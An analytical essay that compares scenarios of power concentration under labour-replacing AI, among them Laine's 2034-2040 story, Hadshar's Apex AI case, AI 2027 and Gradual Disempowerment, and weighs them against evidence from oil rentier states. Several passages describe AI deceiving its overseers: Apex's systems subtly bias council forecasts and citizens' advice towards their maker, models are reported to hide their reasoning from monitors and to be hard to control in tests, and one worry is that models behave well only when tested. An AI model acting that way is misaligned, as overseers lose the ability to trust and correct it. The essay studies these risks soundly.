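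In 2034 China's ruling party tells citizens to "eat bitterness", which means accepting that average living standards will stay at about $37,000 a head while the state spends the gains on robots. A few years later, after a power struggle, the party commits to ensuring that at least one billion Han Chinese will always exist. They are to live in families, be free to have children, and consume at least as much as someone in a rich country could on $40,000 a year in 2025. The party keeps strict control of ideology and strategy permanently.

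A minimum of one billion would still allow the population to fall by about 400 million from today's level. The promise doesn't cover China's ethnic minorities, and by 2040 Xinjiang is one of the regions where AI runs huge amounts of machinery without human involvement. Laine leaves open what has become of the people there. Nobody outside the party can enforce the promise. One reader nevertheless liked the idea of governments making such commitments while they still need their people, and suggested an amendment to the US constitution. The reader added that the AI systems that enforce the law, if they really obey it, might keep the promise more faithfully than an average president or dictator would.

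China makes its promise in response to events in North Korea, whose rulers let much of the population starve and forcibly sterilise the rest, except for about 10,000 senior officials. Some people in the story suspect that China allowed this partly as a trial run for its own population. In other dictatorships, people have enough to eat but live under constant surveillance. The cruellest rulers, protected by robot bodyguards, torment and kill civilians for amusement. Cheap drones have removed the risk of a revolt.

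North Koreans had no real vote to lose. Whatever protection they had came from the regime's need for workers and soldiers, so theirs is the purest case of the intelligence curse in the scenario. The curse explains why nobody inside the country can stop the rulers, but only partly explains why the rulers don't feed the population. A state with an automated economy could feed 25 million people for very little, so the rulers must also be malicious or completely indifferent.

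### An economy that its owners can't follow

In 2033 manufacturers ship 40 million humanoid robots, which do the work of about 80 million people because they can work longer hours. Robots then take over more of the work of building robots, and their numbers grow very quickly.

| Year | Robot labour, in human workers | Growth on the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2035 | 1 billion | |
| 2036 | 3 billion | 3 times |
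| 2037 | 15 billion | 5 times |
| 2038 | 90 billion | 6 times |
| 2039 | 600 billion | 6.7 times |
| 2040 | 4.5 trillion | 7.5 times |

If about 9 billion people are alive in 2040, the last figure equals 500 robot workers per person. By then, the world's manufacturing output is more than a thousand times its 2025 level. Most of it goes to competition between states, rivalries within the elite and, increasingly, AI activity that has almost nothing to do with people.

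Laine expects governments to struggle to spend more than 1% of their resources on humans. Funding for people has become like foreign aid, which has moral support but no powerful group behind it. But 1% of resources that have grown a thousandfold is ten times the original total, so he thinks everyone could be comfortable within a few years if the worst client states reform. A population could therefore be richer than any in history and still depend on a budget item that its government is always tempted to cut.

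By this time the owners have lost control too. They hold the assets on paper and could give orders, but they no longer understand what the machines are doing, and they see no reason to stop anything while their recorded wealth keeps rising. AI systems make nearly all decisions, even where their official role is to advise. In 2037 the United States and China fire high-speed projectiles at each other's unmanned bases on Mars, and AI diplomats settle the matter by dividing up the solar system while the projectiles are still accelerating. The settlement is probably the largest transfer of property in history, and no legislature takes part in it.

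Laine explains how people could lose control of machines that obey them. If a thousand people give orders to a thousand obedient AIs, what happens next depends on which orders bring in the most power. An owner who sets aside some land and output for people falls behind one who doesn't, like the generous states in Drago and Laine's argument. Owners who dislike this race can leave it, but they then lose their influence over what happens.

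A reader asked why humans would need to understand the world if their AIs were fully helpful. An owner could tell an AI to prevent anything the owner would regret. Greater understanding would not help against a rival who grows faster, so this ending seems to depend mostly on competition. Another reader doubted that competition would be so harsh. Protecting what people care about might take so little of an enormous economy that even a fierce rival would gain almost nothing by abandoning it. Laine agreed that this was a good point but thought that more intelligence would make competition tighter. He saw plausible arguments for two long-run outcomes, one in which competition uses up every spare resource and one in which some arrangement becomes impossible to change.

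Only the unalterable arrangement would leave a human elite in charge permanently. The scenario begins with an elite escaping accountability and ends much closer to gradual disempowerment, in which the elite loses control along with everyone else. The mid-2030s therefore illustrate an entrenched elite better than 2040 does, because American leaders still make real decisions then and no longer need the public's support to carry them out.

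### Would AI really take this long?

Several readers thought the later years of the scenario were far too slow, and one complained that AI progress seems to slow down mysteriously around 2030. Laine replied that progress doesn't slow down. From about 2028, AI systems do AI research at unprecedented speed, though they sometimes have to run expensive experiments, but people stop noticing the improvements because by then a lack of intelligence limits hardly anything in the economy. The counterargument was that a robot economy able to grow as fast as grass, which can double in a week or less, might be only a year or two away at that point, whereas Laine seemed to expect the economy to double about once a year for decades.

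That description fits the robot factories on Mars but understates what happens on Earth, where robot labour multiplies by 5 to 7.5 each year, doubling every four or five months. The disagreement is about the years before 2035, when the scenario has superhuman mathematicians but the American economy grows by only 5% a year.

Some forecasters expect faster change, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a team that writes AI scenarios. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents the team's best-known scenario and names Laine as one of its forerunners. While the team was working on it, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, moved from 2027 to 2028. Other members gave dates in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to hold superintelligence back until 2040.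 Even with this delay, only 8% of Americans in the scenario have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo about it. The scenario has no long period in which people are paid to approve AI's decisions.

The slow start depends heavily on AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing which experiments to run. In the scenario, Anthropic's automated researchers of 2028 are superhuman at any short task but not vastly better than people at choosing experiments. Yet most competent organisations stop hiring purely technical people at about the same time, and a reader asked whether this meant that AI had already matched the research taste of the best humans. If it had, the slow start would be harder to explain, because good taste reduces the number of expensive experiments that research needs, and Laine expects slow progress mainly because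 of those experiments.

The speed matters because voters choose between retraining and robot licences in an election held after office work ends and before robot armies arrive. If those two changes came only eighteen months apart, many democracies would have no national election in between. Whoever controlled the leading AI systems at the time would then matter much more, and the local families with licences would hardly matter.

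### Governments or companies?

Another reader expected Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to have more or less replaced the US government by the end of the story, because their robots would give them control of force. Laine disagreed, arguing that politicians are good at recognising serious threats to their own power and that the AI companies would be competing with each other while facing a single government. The reader replied that the American government was becoming less capable and that too many people could veto its decisions. The reader added that a company able to do everyone's job could build an automated army before officials reacted, and that its AI might be persuasive enough to convince the public that the company was the more legitimate ruler.

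Laine's argument looks stronger for the years he describes in most detail. In his version of 2026, the companies need the government for power connections, building permits and relief from tariffs on chips, and they tend to follow its hints. He also pointed out that companies don't appear in the scenario in the middle and late 2030s, which is a real gap. By 2040 there are many trillionaires, each with tens of millions of robots, but the scenario doesn't explain whether the trillionaires answer to the people in government, control them or are the same people.

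### How the early years have turned out

Laine wrote at the start of 2025, so the first part of his scenario can already be compared with what happened. Some of his predictions about the technology were very good. He expected AI to win gold easily at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2026. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard.

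Laine also expected freely downloadable models to stay within a year of the leading companies' models. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the gap at about three months, but he compared them only with models the public can use, and the companies have better ones. Laine foresaw this too. In his story, Anthropic keeps its largest models to itself, mainly because they cost so much to run. Axios (November 2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, reported that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. They are holding these models back for a more worrying reason than Laine's, which is that the models have been hard to control in internal tests.

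His political predictions have a more mixed record. AI figured in the 2026 American midterms but decided few races, much as he expected. He also expected AI companies to want the prestige of defence work and to follow the government's hints, but Anthropic got into the dispute with the US Department of War that Stead and Hobbs treat as a warning shot.

The scenario's most important miss so far is about whether AI models obey. In the story, promising research in late 2025 and early 2026 offsets earlier signs that models resist correction, and by 2027 most people at Anthropic think that getting AI to do what it is told won't be a problem. Readers noticed at the time how much depended on this, and one worried that models would recognise the tests and behave well only during them. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models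 increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. Laine predicted that models' written reasoning would become harder to read, but he was more hopeful that other methods would make up for it. The institute thinks they can't yet fully do so.

Laine's correct predictions show that he understood AI development well enough to see nearly two years ahead, which few people managed. They are weak evidence that his slow version is right, because people who expect a much faster transformation would have predicted most of the same things for 2026. They also hardly test the political argument, because nearly all the steps at which people lose their leverage over the powerful come after 2027 and depend on choices by voters, officials and party leaders that no benchmark measures. His wrong prediction about obedience could matter more than all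 the correct ones. If AI systems don't reliably do what they are told, the owners could lose control long before 2040, and the rich families of the 2030s might never become entrenched.

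## Who ends up in charge in other versions of the story?

Ordinary people lose most of their influence in nearly every version, but writers disagree about who gains it. Laine's scenario puts American leaders in charge in the mid-2030s, but by 2040 they can't follow what their machines are doing. Other versions end with company owners, a committee of executives and officials, the state, or nobody in control. What a country should do depends partly on who is likely to gain power. Hadshar points out that stricter government oversight would make it harder for an AI company to seize power but could make it easier for officials.

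### Private owners behind working elections

In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar imagined a country like the United States that still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates, relying more and more on AI systems from the big technology companies. These systems favour candidates who approve of the companies' actions. Nobody has a job, so campaigns are about what the state will hand out, and whoever offers the most wins. Voters are getting richer and are happy to go along with this. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and influence what people believe, for example about whether AI systems deserve rights.

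The owners in this story presumably pay a lot of tax, because the benefits need funding. Voters can remove any politician, but they can't overrule the owners on war or investment because nobody who disagrees with the owners gets nominated. The entrenchment is narrower than in a country where three AI companies can defeat a tax, but it would be harder to notice because voters keep getting what they ask for.

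Wealth drives the change, partly because it pays for a better understanding of events. Hadshar expects the richest companies and governments to have private models, enough chips to run millions of copies of them, and far more data. They could work out what was happening long before anyone with a public model did. Besides voters, she worries about how journalists and the Supreme Court will get their information, because she thinks such groups may be more important checks on the powerful than the public as a whole.

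The nominations are the least convincing part of this story. American voters choose most of their parties' candidates in primary elections, so insiders can't just keep a critic off the ballot. A party that suspected bias could also run a different AI itself, since freely downloadable models aren't far behind the best public ones. For this story to work, the companies' systems would have to be so much better at helping parties win elections that every party kept using them anyway.

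Today's elite might resist too. Hadshar's interviewer asked why people who are already rich and influential would let a much smaller group push them aside. Hadshar answered that wars, unemployment and arguments about AI rights would distract them, and that they might not be able to tell ordinary collusion from a permanent loss of power. They could also be easy to buy off, since anyone with capital would be getting very rich. That seems plausible for people who only own shares, but less so for the head of a large bank or a rival technology company, who would have a lot to lose and the staff to see what was happening.

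In a more extreme variant, Hadshar's profile suggests that a company with a monopoly on the best AI could end up with more than 99% of the world's resources if it kept growing faster than everyone else. Suppose it starts with 1% of world output, which is more than any company has today, and doubles its output every year while everyone else grows by 5%. It would reach 99% in a little over 14 years. If the technology spread enough for everyone else to grow by 50% a year, it would take about 32 years, and if rivals caught up completely, the company would never reach 99%. The profile says there are many complications. Keeping the monopoly for that long looks like the biggest one.

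In his short novel *Manna* (2003), Marshall Brain anticipated that the same technology could lead to very different societies, depending on who owned it. In the American half, software replaces fast-food managers before robots can do the cooking, and gives workers step-by-step instructions through headsets. Later, robots replace the workers too, and the unemployed live in cheap welfare dormitories. In the Australian half, similar machines keep everyone in comfort because each citizen owns a share of them. Brain is less convincing on how a country could get from one to the other, since his Australian society starts as a private project that sells shares to anyone who wants to join.

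### Executives and officials together

The written scenario in Hadshar's profile begins in 2029, when a fictional company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists. Apex's AI then improves very quickly, and competitors, including some in China, are only months behind. The US government is afraid of losing to China, so it puts all American AI development under a secret Oversight Council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

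By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. Apex wants to merge with its rival Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60% of the computing power used to train and run American AI. The president proposes to block the merger, but his proposal fails after the council's economic models forecast that blocking it will let China overtake the United States and cause the economy to collapse. All the council's AI systems run on Apex's technology and subtly favour Apex in ways that less advanced models can't detect. When citizens ask their own AI advisers, most of which come from one of the two companies, the advisers tell them the merger is good for the country. By 2035 the executives could take over the council openly, but they don't need to.

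The president never loses the legal power to stop the merger, and Apex is two votes short of a majority on the council. Apex's power comes from controlling what the other six members know. So the story depends on a bias staying hidden for years, even though foreign governments and, before the merger, Paradox's own engineers would gain a lot by exposing it. In the scenario, Chinese developers are close behind in 2029, yet by 2035 the American economy has tripled and other countries have stagnated. The scenario doesn't explain how such a small lead became so large. The profile does call the scenario very stylised.

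It is also unclear whether this version is lawful. If Apex secretly trained its systems to mislead the government, that would be closer to a slow coup than to gradual entrenchment. But the profile adds that a model could become biased towards its maker because nobody thought carefully about how its training might skew it. An accidental bias would be legal, and investigators would find no plot.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a similar partnership that forms without any hidden bias. Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, presents it as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome. In his scenario, governments want growth and fear China, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land use, energy and data. They then help pay for AI development, choose which companies to back and protect them from spies. Eventually the boundary between the state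 and the industry disappears. Carvalho calls the result the "AI complex" and stresses that nobody has to plan it.

The complex then absorbs much of the economy. Government backing lets AI companies borrow cheaply and buy up land, power plants and chip makers. They can also take their customers' profits through what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose a firm spends $5 million a year on staff, and an AI company offers to do the same work for $1 million. The firm accepts and dismisses its staff. If rebuilding the workforce would now cost $7 million a year, the AI company can raise its price to nearly that much, which is more than the firm originally spent on staff.

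A competing AI company could ruin this plan by charging less. Carvalho thinks suppliers could easily collude if the government had limited their number. But the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, while he was writing, and he thought this made it much more likely that advanced AI would be inexpensive. Model makers would then have little power over their customers, and the profits might go instead to whoever built the most popular applications, just as Google and Amazon made more from the internet than the firms that supplied its equipment.

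In Carvalho's account, the complex gains political power through the budget. Income tax revenue falls just as more people need welfare, so the government has to negotiate a tax deal with the AI companies, and the companies get a say in how the money is spent. They can also punish a critic by cutting off access to their models, or by supplying an AI agent that works slightly worse than it should, which the critic would struggle to prove.

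Carvalho also warns that elites might stop needing workers at all, a danger that cheap AI wouldn't remove. They might withdraw into isolated palaces and eventually see no reason for everyone else to exist. Peter Frase's *Four Futures* (2016) describes something similar in imagining four societies after full automation. In one, goods are abundant, but a small class owns the patents and copyrights and charges everyone else to use them. In another, resources are scarce and the rich get rid of the people they no longer employ. Frase saw that people who lost their jobs could become either customers or a burden, depending partly on how scarce resources were. Carvalho's worst case requires elites to be callous as well as independent of workers, and he gives much better reasons to expect independence than callousness.

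*AI 2027*, the fast scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's team, also puts executives and officials in charge if AI turns out to be obedient. In a summary of that outcome on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says power goes by default to a group of between ten and ninety-nine technology oligarchs and members of the executive branch. They are too divided to be crushingly dictatorial, but Alexander thinks "technofeudalism" would be a fair name for their rule. An arms race drives the scenario. The US government realises in early 2027 that AI could be decisive in cyberwarfare and starts treating AI companies like defence contractors. China steals the leading American model and almost keeps up. Most of the economy runs without human workers by about 2029, so American voters get one presidential election in which to react.

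Alexander's summary doesn't explain why such a divided group would be able to keep everyone else out. Rivals at the top often look for allies below them. Medieval kings, for example, granted privileges to towns partly to get support against their barons. An oligarch who was losing to the others could offer voters a larger share of the AI income. The group could prevent this by agreeing never to appeal to the public, but a group that could keep such an agreement wouldn't be very divided.

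### The state

A government can usually take what it wants from a company on its own territory, because it has the police and the courts. The United States did something like this in the Second World War, when, as Carvalho mentions, Henry Ford's car factories switched to making bombers. A government has the same power over any AI company with data centres in its country, however clever the company's models are, at least until the company has enough force of its own to refuse.

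In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it could act. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and had said that it did not create a licensing requirement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that the result was a licensing system in practice.

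So a leading AI company couldn't keep its best models on sale for those nineteen days against the government's wishes. This supports Laine's view that politicians can deal with a company that threatens them. It is weaker evidence about a later stage, because in 2026 the federal budget didn't depend on Anthropic's taxes and customers could switch to other companies' models. A government that got most of its revenue and its economic forecasts from one company would have much more to lose from the same order.

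The episode is also poor evidence that citizens were in control. Officials could overrule the owners, but The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the government wouldn't say how the framework worked, so the public couldn't find out what rules the officials were following.

To become entrenched, American officials would have to stop voters from removing them, an obstacle China's rulers don't face. They could do this illegally with AI systems personally loyal to the head of state. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Hadshar argues that competition among AI companies wouldn't prevent this, because the government could demand loyal systems from all of them. A lawful route would take longer. Officials might give licences to friendly companies and delay the others, and the friendly companies' money and models would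 then help the ruling party at the next election. This would be a familiar kind of corruption involving a more powerful product, but the scenarios include very little about how it could defeat an opposition that still had courts, state governments and rich donors on its side.

### Nobody

*Gradual Disempowerment* ends with every human group, including the owners, losing control. It argues that people influence the economy, culture and the state openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these systems can't run without human work and thinking. AI removes that need, and voting and buying then become less effective too.

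David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, explained the process to 80,000 Hours in an interview published in January 2026. In the economy, competition pushes people out of important decisions even if everyone likes having them there. Letting a human surgeon operate would seem as irresponsible as letting a visiting child do it. Culture changes because it no longer has to keep people alive and productive. Duvenaud mentions the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex and no longer exists. AI systems could create ideas just as bad for people and spread them among themselves, and those ideas would survive because machines don't need to have children.

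States would change because unemployed citizens would have a lot of free time and depend on public payments. Duvenaud expects many of them to become full-time activists, since persuading the government would be their only way to get richer. Politics would become less stable, and a government that found a way to ignore its citizens would have an advantage over one that kept responding.

Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. When people lose their wages, they depend on the state to tax AI companies and pass on the money. But the state now depends more on those companies than on voters, and AI systems produce most of what voters read. Voters may read that humans are an expensive burden and that putting human interests first is prejudice. If enough people believe this, they'll stop asking for the money. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if every AI system does exactly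 what its operator wants.

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Hadshar's at the research organisation Forethought, accepts that most people could lose their influence this way but doubts that the elite would. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which he describes as very rough notes, he points out that when wages disappear, the income goes to the human owners of capital. People with money would still decide what kind of culture sells. Perhaps a few dozen people control the United States, China and the top AI companies. If AI is reliable, each of them can ask a truthful, superhumanly clever AI adviser whether they are about to lose everything. They would have a strong reason to make a deal with one another and would be few enough to manage it. Davidson guesses that, with obedient AI, everyone losing power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe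 from AI that doesn't obey.

Jan Kulveit, the paper's lead author, replied that Davidson was wrong to picture states and large companies as tools of the people at the top, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. British tax officials still work for "His Majesty's Revenue and Customs". Centuries ago the king had a say in what the tax was and could spend the money, but now he has almost no say. An AI that faithfully served the British state could similarly leave ministers with little say in government. Government AI could instead serve one person, such as the US president, but Kulveit says this would turn a republic into a personal dictatorship, and he expects both the American state and its citizens to fight it.

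Another commenter objected that kings hadn't lost their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, James II lost his throne, and later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to them. On this view, the British monarchy is a better precedent for a violent AI takeover followed by peaceful surrenders elsewhere. The objection seems right about the kings who resisted. But Kulveit's example shows that an institution can keep its name and its official head for centuries while control of it passes to someone else.

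Good advice might also fail to solve the problem. Duvenaud compares the situation to the approach of a world war, which everybody can see coming but may even hasten by trying to prevent it. A commenter who co-wrote the paper added that a ruler might knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power and let an AI take over afterwards. Once some rulers took that deal, the rest would have to match them or fall behind. Davidson replied that this still required AI that didn't represent its owner's interests, since otherwise the owner could hand over to a successor that did.

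Davidson also tried to make the best case for the paper himself and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, about twenty companies lead in AI, and hundreds of smaller ones adapt their models. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so truthful advice gradually becomes less common. Rival countries can't make a binding deal because each one's AI would first have to inspect the other's code and training data, which neither country would allow. The people in power don't expect to die, so they feel little urgency.

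The two sides disagree partly because they imagine different numbers of people in charge. A few dozen rulers with honest advisers could probably save themselves, as Davidson says, but hundreds of competing executives and officials might not. The paper's final step, in which even the last owners lose control, is therefore the hardest to accept, and it becomes harder the more concentrated power already is. For most people, the result would be similar whether humans or AIs ended up in charge. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that people working on gradual disempowerment consider the distinction arbitrary. She partly agrees, and says she draws it mainly to make the subject more manageable.

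Davidson adds that handing decisions to AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes ordinary delegation, in which people can still change the goals and rules or take back the authority, from permanent disempowerment, in which they have lost their influence and have no realistic way of restoring it. A president who lets AI draft the budget has only delegated the work, unless nobody in the government could write a different budget or judge whether the AI's was any good.

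### What all the versions share

All these writers expect people's work to lose its value while people keep most of their formal rights. In Hadshar's story, voters still vote and the president could still veto the merger. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, even the owners could keep their legal titles. Whoever ends up in power gets there because other people can no longer threaten to withhold anything important and rely on AI systems they can't check.

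These versions also include very little organised resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and a similar scenario for this. He notes that both contain many feedback loops that make things worse and none that slow the process down. The people in them barely react to what is happening, whereas real people act on what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does. In the same way, fear of losing their jobs and influence could lead people to form movements and demand new laws long before AI could replace them, and the largest upheaval might come from that conflict. Jedlička doesn't claim that the resistance would win, but leaving it out of a scenario makes it much easier for someone to end up in charge unopposed.

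## Does the history of oil states support the comparison?

Oil states are the nearest thing to a test of these scenarios. Their governments have relied for decades on income that hardly depends on most citizens' work, and their citizens have had plenty of time to resist. Drago and Laine cite this history to argue that rulers with such an income stop investing in people, but oil states differ enormously in how well they treat their citizens. How well a government treats people also doesn't show whether they can hold it to account or remove it. There is stronger evidence that oil keeps unelected rulers in power, though scholars still dispute it.

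### How oil money could free a government from its citizens

In a 1970 essay on Iran, the economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning, a country whose government receives large rents from abroad. He observed that such a government can grow without taxing its citizens, which leaves it free to bribe some groups and coerce others. Hazem Beblawi later narrowed the definition to require that the rents go directly to the state and that only a few people produce them, while everyone else helps spend or distribute them. A coffee-exporting country doesn't qualify, because coffee needs many workers and the money goes first to private growers and traders. In 1987 Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited *The Rentier State*, in which Luciani contrasted states that tax production with states that mainly allocate money from elsewhere. Smith and Waldner recount in *Rethinking the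 Resource Curse* that writers of that period condensed the theory into the slogan "no representation without taxation".

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) separates the ways oil wealth might hinder democracy. A king who needed taxes had to bargain with the people who paid them, and some historians trace the demand for representation in early modern England and France to that bargaining. A ruler with oil can keep taxes low and avoid the bargain. He can also spend the money on jobs and favours to reduce dissent, and on more police and soldiers to suppress the dissent that remains.

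The link between taxes and representation has weaker support than the slogan "no taxation without representation" suggests. The political scientist John Waterbury pointed out that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts but hardly ever demands for democracy. *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015) describes an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Blora, a district of Indonesia, that offers some evidence that people treat tax money and windfalls differently. Villagers in the taxation group later monitored public officials more closely, and those in the windfall group didn't. People may well be more watchful over money they have paid in themselves, but a village experiment can't show whether watchful citizens could win concessions from a dictator.

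Other theorists think oil mainly affects rulers' motives. Control of the oil makes office more valuable, so rulers do more to stay in power. AI income could have the same effect, and a larger one if AI came to produce most of a country's wealth.

### Does oil keep dictators in power?

Ross's 2001 study of 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 found that those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after he allowed for several other differences. But countries such as Saudi Arabia and Portugal differ in religion, history and much else besides oil, and no study can measure every difference.

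In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) tried to avoid this problem by following each of 163 countries over time, using data that went back to 1800. Among the 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, eight seemed to become less democratic as resource income rose, 19 seemed to become more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no general resource curse.

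Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that judging the effect of oil requires comparing countries that have it with countries that don't. Oil states had become somewhat more democratic since the 1970s, but other countries had become much more so. Oil may therefore have held back democracy even in states that became more democratic.

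Andersen and Ross also argued that most of those two centuries were irrelevant. No country produced a significant amount of oil before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, a handful of Western companies kept most of the profit from poorer countries' oil. Governments then seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, those without oil did so more than twice as often. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as oil producers, the gap was fivefold.

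This timing is the best evidence that oil money itself matters. A country's religion and colonial past didn't change in the 1970s, so they can't easily explain why oil states fell behind afterwards. Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove the nationalisations were responsible, because the records are too poor.

Oil's average effect on a country's level of democracy looks much smaller than the gap in transitions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowered the score by one to five points over five years, depending on the year Andersen and Ross assumed the curse began. Oil explained only about 3% of the changes over time in oil producers' scores. Andersen and Ross think these figures are too low because they combine dictatorships, which oil seems to preserve, with democracies, which it seems not to affect. Even so, most of the changes in these countries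 had other causes.

Reviewers of the literature disagree about how widely oil has hindered democracy. In a 2015 review, Ross cites a statistical summary of 29 studies, which found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. He also notes that no country with more oil and gas income than Mexico had successfully become democratic since 1960. Smith and Waldner agree that Middle Eastern producers stayed autocratic, but point out that Latin American producers became democratic and that results were mixed in Africa and Southeast Asia. They think the oil curse is found overwhelmingly in the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula.

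Smith and Waldner also suspect that the smallest of these monarchies distort the statistics through survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. If oil helped a few tiny sheikhdoms become separate countries when a larger neighbour might otherwise have absorbed them, the data would contain several extra oil-rich autocracies even if oil had no effect on how rulers treated opponents. When they correct for this bias, they no longer find an oil curse.

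There is a good case against treating oil as a universal cause of dictatorship. But even if oil helps only certain kinds of regime survive, the comparison still matters for AI, because some governments that acquire labour-replacing AI will be monarchies or one-party states. The oil evidence suggests that income from AI would help those rulers stay in power.

### Why Oman shared its oil money and Equatorial Guinea didn't

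Many studies find that oil states provide worse health care and education than other countries with the same income. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) explains that this comparison is unfair because the income itself comes partly from oil. If oil raises a country's income from $3,000 to $20,000 per person, its schools may be worse than those of an industrial country with the same income but still much better than they would have been without oil.

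In *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (2013), Brock Smith instead studied countries that had little resource wealth before making major resource discoveries. Afterward, incomes and education levels rose and fewer infants died, but democratic institutions weakened. This fits gradual entrenchment better than it fits the intelligence curse, since people's lives improved while they lost some control over the government.

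Countries differ widely around these averages. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both received slightly more than $8,000 of resource income per person between 1995 and 2014. Both had been desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the Middle Eastern average was 32. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109 per thousand, still above the sub-Saharan African average of 89. Child and infant deaths are slightly different measures, but that can't explain the gap between a 94% fall and a 59% fall. In Equatorial Guinea, President Obiang's small entourage kept the oil money, and most people remained in abject poverty.

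Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers share their income when an organised mass movement threatens to take over the central government. Oman had oil money for several years before its ruler shared any. Sultan Said distrusted debt and education, and told British diplomats that they had lost India because "you educated the people". In 1968 he gave 75% of the budget to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education.

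By then Sultan Said was fighting a rebellion in Oman's southern region of Dhofar. The rebels complained mainly that the country stayed poor while its oil income grew and its neighbours prospered. In 1968 they became openly Marxist and set out to liberate the whole country, and in 1969 another group began organising young people in the rest of Oman. After that group attacked the armed forces, Said's son Qaboos and his British backers deposed Said in July 1970.

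The new sultan, Qaboos, began providing schools, clinics and water within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June 1970 to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 to 68 by 1973. Oil income was growing so fast that he could pay for both these services and the army. In 1975 he still spent 45% of a far larger budget on defence and security. His army defeated the rebels in Dhofar by 1976.

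By the earlier calculation about schooling, a ruler who gets no extra tax from an educated child will pay for the school only if the votes and order it brings are worth its full cost. Said thought they were worth almost nothing. Qaboos inherited the same oil and the same lack of taxpayers, but he thought order depended on development.

Oman could be a special case, since British advisers had so much influence there, so Eibl and Hertog also tested their explanation on countries around the world from 1950 onwards. They compared each threatened oil state with a weighted mix of unthreatened countries that had followed a similar path beforehand. In the 15 years after a threat emerged, secondary school enrolment rose by 15 percentage points more than in the comparison group, and access to health care and education became more equal. Threats to the government had no consistent effect in countries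 without oil. Separatist rebellions didn't have one either, since their supporters want their own state and are hard to win over with public services. The result held for left-wing movements but not for religious or fascist ones, though there were too few religious and fascist movements to be confident about that difference.

This is good evidence that rulers with rents don't always neglect their people, but it is no evidence that they become accountable. Qaboos stayed in power until he died in 2020, and no Omani election could have removed him. Repression also increased after threats to oil states, so their rulers seem to have relied on both schools and police.

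### Would AI remove the threat of revolt?

Drago and Laine give three reasons why Oman's example shouldn't reassure anyone living under an autocrat with labour-replacing AI. Even a frightened ruler would have no economic reason to invest in people. He could return to repression once the danger had passed. And with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones, he could spot nearly every threat and defeat an armed uprising, so he would have little to fear.

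Oman's later history counts against the second reason. Left-wing movements had virtually disappeared there by the late 1970s, yet the state went on providing generous services. Eibl and Hertog think welfare programmes tend to last because cutting them gives opponents something to unite around. But if surveillance kept opponents from uniting, a ruler could cut services safely, so the third reason would make the second one hold after all.

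The third reason is by far the strongest, but it depends on treating the ruler and his security forces as one actor. Said's own son, Qaboos, and Said's British allies overthrew him while the rebels were still fighting in the mountains. Drones that can defeat a guerrilla army don't protect a ruler from relatives and generals who have access to the controls, and a rival might offer schools or cash to gain public support. But in Oman, fear of the rebels persuaded Qaboos and the British to act. Without a threat of revolt, a rival would have less reason to remove a ruler for neglecting the public. Palace politics might therefore help the public occasionally, but it would be a poor substitute for that threat.

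Equatorial Guinea's regime has neglected its people for decades without any of this technology. AI would make such neglect easier in places where organised opposition has so far prevented it.

### What happened to democracies with oil

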